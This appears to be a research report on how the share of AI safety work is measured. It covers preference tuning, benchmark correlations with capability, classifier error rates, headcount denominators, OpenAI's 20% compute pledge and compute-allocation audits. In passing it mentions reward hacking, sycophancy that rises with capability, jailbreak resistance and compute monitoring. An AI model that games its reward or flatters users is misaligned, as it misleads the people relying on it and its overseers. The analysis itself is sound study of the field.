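| *PiKa* | Good instruction-following from little data | Machine-written examples | Win rates |

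Some papers are even further from safety. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) uses "misalignment" to mean a difference between chat assistants' language and what people expect. A familiar example is ChatGPT's overuse of the word "delve". This is a proper use of "misalignment", and the work could show how preference data changes a model in ways nobody chose, but most people would not count overused vocabulary as an AI safety risk.

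### How the published tallies would treat them

Strauss and colleagues use the widest rule. They define alignment as post-training, so all three papers in the table would fit, though they count only work from eleven institutions. In the 2026 journal version, they describe their 1,178 papers as being on "AI risk and reliability" instead of "safety and reliability". The new label fits the contents better, but the number of papers didn't change.

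Their definition also affects one of their main findings, that company research is increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing. Companies could produce that pattern by doing more work on harmful behaviour, or just by publishing more on how to make their chatbots follow instructions.

ETO's rules would include *Safety Alignment* but could either include or exclude *PiKa*, since following instructions better both matches people's intentions more closely and is a general improvement. Riedel and Deibel, who required a concern with transformative AI, would probably leave out *PiKa* and *Human Alignment*.

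A narrow definition doesn't necessarily exclude preference-tuning papers. The AI Safety Research Tracker includes 457 alignment-training papers, a fifth of its total. Many of these may well be about harm, but an abstract about aligning a model with human preferences could belong to any of the three papers above.

### Whether preference tuning should count

The origins of preference tuning are one reason to count it as safety research. Christiano and colleagues wanted to reduce the danger of systems with the wrong objectives, and an alignment team built InstructGPT. But these origins are weak evidence about the thousands of researchers who use the method now. *Safetywashing* describes "safety by association", the habit of treating work as relevant to safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, even if the same paper under other names would pass for ordinary capabilities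 research.

A better argument for counting these papers is that preference tuning reduces harm. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for respectful answers, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic ones than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. The reductions in toxicity and fabrication benefit many users, and under a broad definition they are enough to include that paper. They don't justify including another paper that used the same method but measured no harms.

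Preference tuning also matters for supervising more advanced systems. Askell and colleagues point out that some proposals for aligning such systems have models train or evaluate one another, which may work only if models can learn human preferences accurately and reliably. Research on how preference learning fails is even more closely connected to safety, because one such failure is reward hacking, a form of the problem Christiano and colleagues set out to solve. Still, a method that safety research depends on isn't always safety research, just as work on faster computer chips isn't interpretability research even though interpretability depends on them.

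The main argument against counting preference tuning as safety research is that it mostly makes better products. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A company with no interest in safety would still want that result, because a model less than a hundredth of the size is far cheaper to run. When the two models were the same size, the labellers preferred the tuned model's answers 85% of the time. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the largest categories were writing text (46%), answering open questions (12%) and brainstorming (11%).

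*Safetywashing* lists two arguments of this kind without endorsing them. One is that people prefer more intelligent answers, so training a model to satisfy their preferences also trains it to be more capable in general. The other is that the practice is "business alignment", because the preferences are mostly about tasks such as summarising, editing and completing code. It also lists the opposing view that ability and "aimability" are different, since knowing that a system can do something isn't enough to know whether anyone can direct it. Preference tuning plausibly improves both, so the argument is hard to settle by reasoning alone.

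People can also prefer assistants that are bad for them. A user may like one that agrees with everything they say or keeps them chatting late into the night. Training on such judgments raises a model's win rate but may make it worse for the people using it. A classifier that takes "aligned with human preferences" as a sign of safety would still count a paper about that model as safety research.

### Do alignment scores track capability?

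*Safetywashing* tries to answer part of this question with data. Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They combined each model's scores into one number, using the dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on this number with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to do worse on safety. They repeated the comparison with training compute in place of this number, for the 21 models where they could estimate it.

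| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Better answers in conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer the model's answers | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral rules | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% | −15.2% |
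| Sycophancy | Doesn't just agree with the user | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

The first two rows are the study's alignment benchmarks. Tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench looks much like another such test, and Chatbot Arena is fairly close. About half of all the safety benchmarks in the study tracked general ability, but resistance to jailbreaks did not, which is a reason to treat a paper like *Safety Alignment* differently from one like *PiKa*. More capable models were also more sycophantic, so the models with the best alignment scores could be among the worst at telling users they are wrong.

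The study's sample of 26 models is small, and several belong to the same families. Even if all 26 had a Chatbot Arena score, a correlation of 62% would have a margin of error from roughly 30% to 80%, which includes values that Ren and colleagues regard as low (below 40%). The result for MT-Bench is more secure. The study leaves out transparency, hidden backdoors and the detection of unusual behaviour because these had no well-established benchmarks. A test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero, so a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues say.

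Comparing different models doesn't show what preference tuning does to any one of them. InstructGPT gives better evidence, because Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 without making it larger. People liked the tuned model's answers much more, but at first it did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax" and later greatly reduced it. Preference scores can therefore rise while scores on ability tests fall. Higher preference scores don't necessarily mean that a model is safer, though, since the labellers mostly liked that InstructGPT followed instructions.

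Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can avoid the problem by comparing versions of the same model, but think such rules are too easy to ignore once a benchmark becomes popular. They recommend designing benchmarks on which more capable models don't automatically score higher, and publishing each benchmark's correlation with capability. Ren and other coauthors followed this advice in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. Larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest. A preference-tuning paper that reported a gain on this kind of benchmark would offer better evidence of improved safety than one that reported only a higher win rate.

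## How definitions and errors change the estimates

Alignment training makes up a fifth of the safety papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker, so a reader who doesn't regard preference tuning as safety research needs a different total. The tracker's subdomains are enough to calculate one:

| Papers counted | Number | Share of 55,794 accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 subdomains | 2,328 | 4.2% |
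| Without alignment training | 1,871 | 3.4% |
| Also without adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards | 1,088 | 2.0% |
| Also without interpretability | 431 | 0.8% |

This is arithmetic, not a judgment about what should count, and the order of the rows is arbitrary. For example, someone who includes alignment training but not interpretability would count 1,671 papers, or 3.0%. Of the 431 papers in the last row, 164 are about scalable oversight, 55 about tests for dangerous capabilities, 53 about monitoring, and the rest about nine smaller topics.

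Removing a whole subdomain is a crude way to apply a definition, because it excludes papers on stronger refusals along with papers on better summaries. If half of the 457 alignment-training papers were about preventing harm, removing only the other half would leave about 2,100 papers, or 3.8%.

Depending on the definition, a reader could defend almost any figure between 1% and 20% for safety's share of conference papers in 2025. In Silva and Oduro's data, safety made up 6.4% of that year's papers and ethics 6.0%, or 12.4% together. When Silva and Oduro reclassified Roytburg and Miller's papers, they found slightly more reliability papers than safety papers. If the same ratio held across the conferences, reliability would add about 7 percentage points and bring the total to nearly 20%. That estimate could be far off, because the ratio comes from papers that somebody had already labelled safety.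 At the low end, counting only the tracker's last row, which holds 19% of its safety papers, would give about 1% of all papers in 2025.

McAleese's list is the natural starting point for counting people. For post-training, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of research projects in the field, gives a figure of more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". That figure covers people who improve models by adjusting their outputs, mostly post-training teams.

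| Who counts | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Technical staff at McAleese's organisations | 620 |
| + policy, governance and advocacy | 1,109 |
| + post-training teams | More than 1,600 |
| + research fellows in 2026, at three months each | More than 2,100 |

Counting post-training as safety work would alone raise the technical estimate by at least 80%. But the two sources may count some of the same company researchers, and Arb Research's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. The last row also mixes two years, so the table is better evidence of how much each choice changes the estimate than of the field's size.

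### What a small error rate does

A classifier's mistakes can change a total as much as a change of definition. Let *s* be the true share of safety papers, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-safety papers that the classifier wrongly labels safety. Then

observed share = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

A classifier's count of safety papers includes the safety papers it finds and the other papers it mislabels. If 200 of 10,000 papers (2%) are about safety, a classifier with 90% recall finds 180 of them. With a false-positive rate of 2%, it also mislabels 196 of the other 9,800. The total is 376 papers, or 3.8%, which is nearly double the true share, and more than half of the papers counted are not about safety. A 2% false-positive rate has such a large effect because non-safety papers outnumber safety papers by 49 to 1.

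Anyone who knows both error rates can work backwards:

*s* = (observed share − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

In the example, (3.76% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) gives back the true 2%. But the result depends heavily on *f*, the false-positive rate. Assuming a rate of 1% would give 3.1%, and assuming 3% would give 0.9%. Assuming 4% would give a negative share, which is impossible, so the assumed error rates don't fit the collection. The formula also breaks down when *r* and *f* are close together, because the denominator is then close to zero. If they are equal, the classifier labels safety papers no more often than other papers, so its labels contain no information about the true share.

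For ETO's classifier, the formula estimates the true share at −16%. The classifier had a precision of 73% and a recall of 80% on a validation set in which about 31% of the articles were about safety, which implies a false-positive rate of about 13%. But only about 2.8% of the two million AI articles in ETO's current data carry the safety label.

The likely reason is that ETO looked for validation articles in and around the field, so the non-safety ones among them were unusually easy to mistake for safety research. Across all AI articles, the false-positive rate can't be above 2.8%, or the mistakes alone would exceed the observed share. That still leaves a wide range:

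| False-positive rate, with recall at 80% | True share | Safety articles among two million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5% | 70,000 |
| 1% | 2.3% | 46,000 |
| 2% | 1.0% | 21,000 |

ETO's published total of about 56,000 lies inside this range, but so do totals less than half as large.

A better way to make the correction is to read a sample of the papers labelled safety and measure the precision directly. The true share is then the observed share times the precision, divided by the recall. Suppose the 10,000 papers in the example, 376 of them labelled safety, come from a much larger collection with the same error rates. Reading 500 labelled papers from that collection would put the precision at 48%, give or take about 4 points, and the true share between 1.8% and 2.2%. Reading 500 non-safety papers to measure *f* would turn up only about ten mistakes, so sampling error would leave *f* anywhere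 from roughly 1% to 3.5% and the true share from 0.3% to 3.1%. Both calculations assume that the researcher knows the recall.

The tracker has no published error rates, but its 2019 results put an upper limit on its false-positive rate that year. It labelled 9 of 2,701 papers as safety, so even if all nine were mistakes, the rate was about 0.3%. The same rate in 2026 would account for only about 40 of the 999 safety papers. Nine is a small count, but even double the rate would account for only about 80.

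The rate may have risen by much more than that. In 2019 few papers were about language models, so few were borderline cases for the tracker's safety class. Now many are, and their abstracts often use words like "aligned" and "trustworthy". It isn't always clear whether such a paper has been misclassified. The formula assumes that every paper has a correct classification, but ETO's human readers disagreed on a quarter of the articles they both marked.

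### How a borderline group inflates growth

Suppose a field has 10 core papers in its first year and 100 a few years later, while the number of borderline papers grows from 1 to 100.

| | First year | Last year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core papers | 10 | 100 | 10-fold |
| Borderline papers | 1 | 100 | 100-fold |
| Both | 11 | 200 | 18-fold |

The borderline group hardly affects the first total but makes up half of the last one, so including it gives 18-fold growth, although core research grew only 10-fold. Including a borderline group that was large from the start lowers the growth estimate instead. If the group had grown from 100 papers to 200, combined growth would have been less than threefold.

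Silva and Oduro's count, which rose 38-fold from 2020 to 2025, is something like the first case. Work on attacking, testing and constraining models grew from about 6 papers (18% of the count) to about 770 (60%). The remaining papers grew from about 28 to about 510, or 18-fold. As a share of all conference papers, they grew about sixfold, compared with 13-fold for the full count. Many people would call attacks on chatbots core safety work and keep the higher figure. But a reader who puts that work outside the field would get a smaller total and about half the growth.

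Classification errors also distort estimates of growth. Assume recall is 90%. If the true share stays at 2% while the false-positive rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, the observed share rises from 2.3% to 3.8%. A constant false-positive rate makes growth look smaller. If that rate is 2%, a tenfold rise in the true share, from 0.5% to 5%, appears as a rise from 2.4% to 6.4%. When a published count grows quickly, the field itself may therefore be growing faster or slower than the count.

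### One group of people, three denominators

The choice of denominator can matter more than any of this. Olson's count of 373 full-time safety staff at four companies was 3.4% of their employees. Here is the same number divided by two other groups:

| Denominator | People | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| All staff at the four companies | 11,000 | 3.4% |
| Their research staff, if a quarter of the total | 2,750 | 13.6% |
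| AI developers in the United States | 519,000 | 0.07% |

The largest share is nearly 200 times the smallest. The research-staff figure is only an illustration, since it assumes the same proportion as in the invented company with 2,000 staff. The third denominator comes from CSET, which estimated the number of people in the United States who design, train, fine-tune, scale and deploy AI systems in March 2026. CSET trained a classifier to recognise these jobs in adverts, then estimated the workforce from employee profiles.

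CSET's estimate of the AI workforce is much smaller than earlier counts, which also included people who use AI tools in other jobs and people whose tasks AI might change. Using one of those earlier counts as the denominator would make the safety share even lower, although the number of safety staff would be the same. AI developers are less than 1% of American workers, so even a tiny false-positive rate in CSET's classifier could add many people to the denominator.

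Dividing McAleese's 620 technical FTEs by CSET's figure of 519,000 developers gives about 0.12%, or roughly one safety researcher for every 800 developers. The true American share is probably lower on his definition, because his list is worldwide and CSET's figure covers only the United States. This ratio describes how society divides its technical labour better than a percentage of one company's staff does. However, it doesn't show whether that company neglects safety, since most of the 519,000 don't work on frontier models.

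Arb Research estimated that safety teams at five big AI companies ranged from less than 1% of all staff at the lowest to less than 5% at the highest. These upper limits are consistent with Olson's average. The table qualifies the percentages with the words "Not counting the AIs".

### Twenty per cent of what?

A company can devote people to safety, and it can also devote compute, the processing power it needs to train and run models. A safety researcher with little compute can write theory or study small models, but can't do much to test an idea on a frontier system.

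OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted someone familiar with the team who said nobody had ever set a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

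These readings give very different amounts. Suppose OpenAI had 100 chips in July 2023 and doubled its stock every year. Over the four years it would have 100, 200, 400 and 800 chips, for a total of 1,500 chip-years.

| Reading of the promise | Chip-years for alignment | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 80 | 5.3% |
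| 20% of whatever the company has each year | 300 | 20% |

The phrase "secured to date" rules out the last row, which is what most people who remember the promise as "20% of OpenAI's compute" have in mind. The promised amount was fixed, so the faster the company grew, the smaller a share of its work the promise became.

Kahn's half-dozen sources said that the Superalignment team never received anything close to 20%, however that figure was interpreted. Its budget came out of the ordinary quarterly allocation, and managers repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't comment, but their accounts are good evidence of what the team received. One source disagreed with the others only about when the trouble started, and Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

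It is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI broke its promise, because that depends on whose compute counts. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many other teams to contribute. In a July 2024 *Letter to OpenAI* from Senator Brian Schatz's office, a group of senators asked what steps the company was taking to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it wasn't doing so, what the percentage was. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024), the company replied that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. It added that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company.

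That reply widened the definition. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI promised compute for aligning superintelligence and described this work as separate from making current models like ChatGPT safer. If all safety work counts, OpenAI can include training models to refuse requests and testing new products, much of which it would have done anyway. And since the four years don't end until July 2027, the company could still technically keep its promise late in that period, long after dissolving the team that the promise helped it recruit.

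Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports a different 20% figure, which is roughly how much OpenAI's new monitoring system adds to the compute used by the work it covers. If that work uses 100 units of compute, monitoring uses another 20, which is a sixth of the combined total. If the system covers a tenth of everything the company runs, it adds only 2% to the company's total. Monitoring is also an operating cost rather than research, so it wouldn't count towards the 2023 promise as OpenAI first worded it.

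In the same announcement, OpenAI said that it had stopped reinforcement-learning training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. A pause like that reduces the total compute in use, so safety's share rises even if the safety teams get no more compute. The higher share would not be evidence of more safety research, although the pause did make a difference to safety.

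### Measuring compute directly

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports Anthropic's first results, for July 13 to 20, 2026. Safety work used about 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development, and AI-driven research used about 12%.

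The 6% is a share of research compute only. If half of Anthropic's chips were serving customers that week, safety research took about 3% of the company's total compute. One week is also a short sample, because a single large training run can temporarily take up much of a company's research compute. The two percentages may also overlap, since an AI agent can run safety experiments. Still, the figure has a date and a stated denominator, which is more than most companies have given for their safety staff.

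A disclosure like this still needs a rule for sorting the work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes one for checking whether companies have slowed down. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort its research into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities", and let an outside auditor verify the result. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities, even if it also makes them safer. Most preference tuning would therefore count as capabilities, whereas counting by the keyword "alignment" would classify it as safety.

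In an invented example, non-capabilities research uses 4% of a company's compute, capabilities research uses 64%, and classifiers that screen for misuse use another 4%. Safety's share is 4% of all compute, about 6% of research compute, or 8% of all compute if the classifiers count as safety work.

Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely, and they list misclassification among the ways a company could cheat. To guard against this, they want companies to describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen in proportion to the compute each one used. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be small enough to check whether capabilities research had fallen from 66% to 20%, as they intend, but too large to measure a safety category of 4%.

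### Headcount when AI does some of the research

OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an "automated alignment researcher" about as good as a human one and then run it on vast compute. If that had worked, AI would have done most of the company's alignment research, and a headcount would have missed that work. AI now does some of the work across AI research, which is why Arb Research's table needed its qualification about AIs.

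Anthropic's 12% doesn't measure how much of its research AI does, because compute use is a poor measure of work. An agent can write a month's worth of code with very little compute, while a person can start a training run that occupies thousands of chips. Outsiders therefore don't know how much work AI adds per researcher, and the amount may differ between safety and other work.

The invented company has 500 research staff, of whom 60 do long-term safety research. Suppose AI agents add the work of half a person for each safety researcher but two people for each of the other 440, perhaps because it is harder to check automatically whether a model is honest than whether it is faster.

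| | Safety | Other research | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 440 | 12% |
| People and agents, in FTEs of work | 90 | 1,320 | 6.4% |

The headcount share stays at 12% while the real share falls to about half of that. If safety research were easier to automate than other research, headcount would understate the real share instead. A company could also double its safety output without hiring anyone, or give its safety team fewer agents than its product teams, and neither would show on the organisation chart.

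Headcount still measures how many people have jobs in the field, which matters to students choosing a career. It also measures how many people inside a company understand the risks well enough to object to a release, resign over it or answer a senator's questions. Using AI agents to run more experiments doesn't increase that number.

People also have to check what the agents produce. In the example, 60 safety researchers supervise agents doing the work of 30 people, so each researcher reviews half a person's output in addition to doing their own work. If the agents did the work of 600 people, each researcher would have ten people's output to review, and supervision would be much thinner even though the headcount was still 60.
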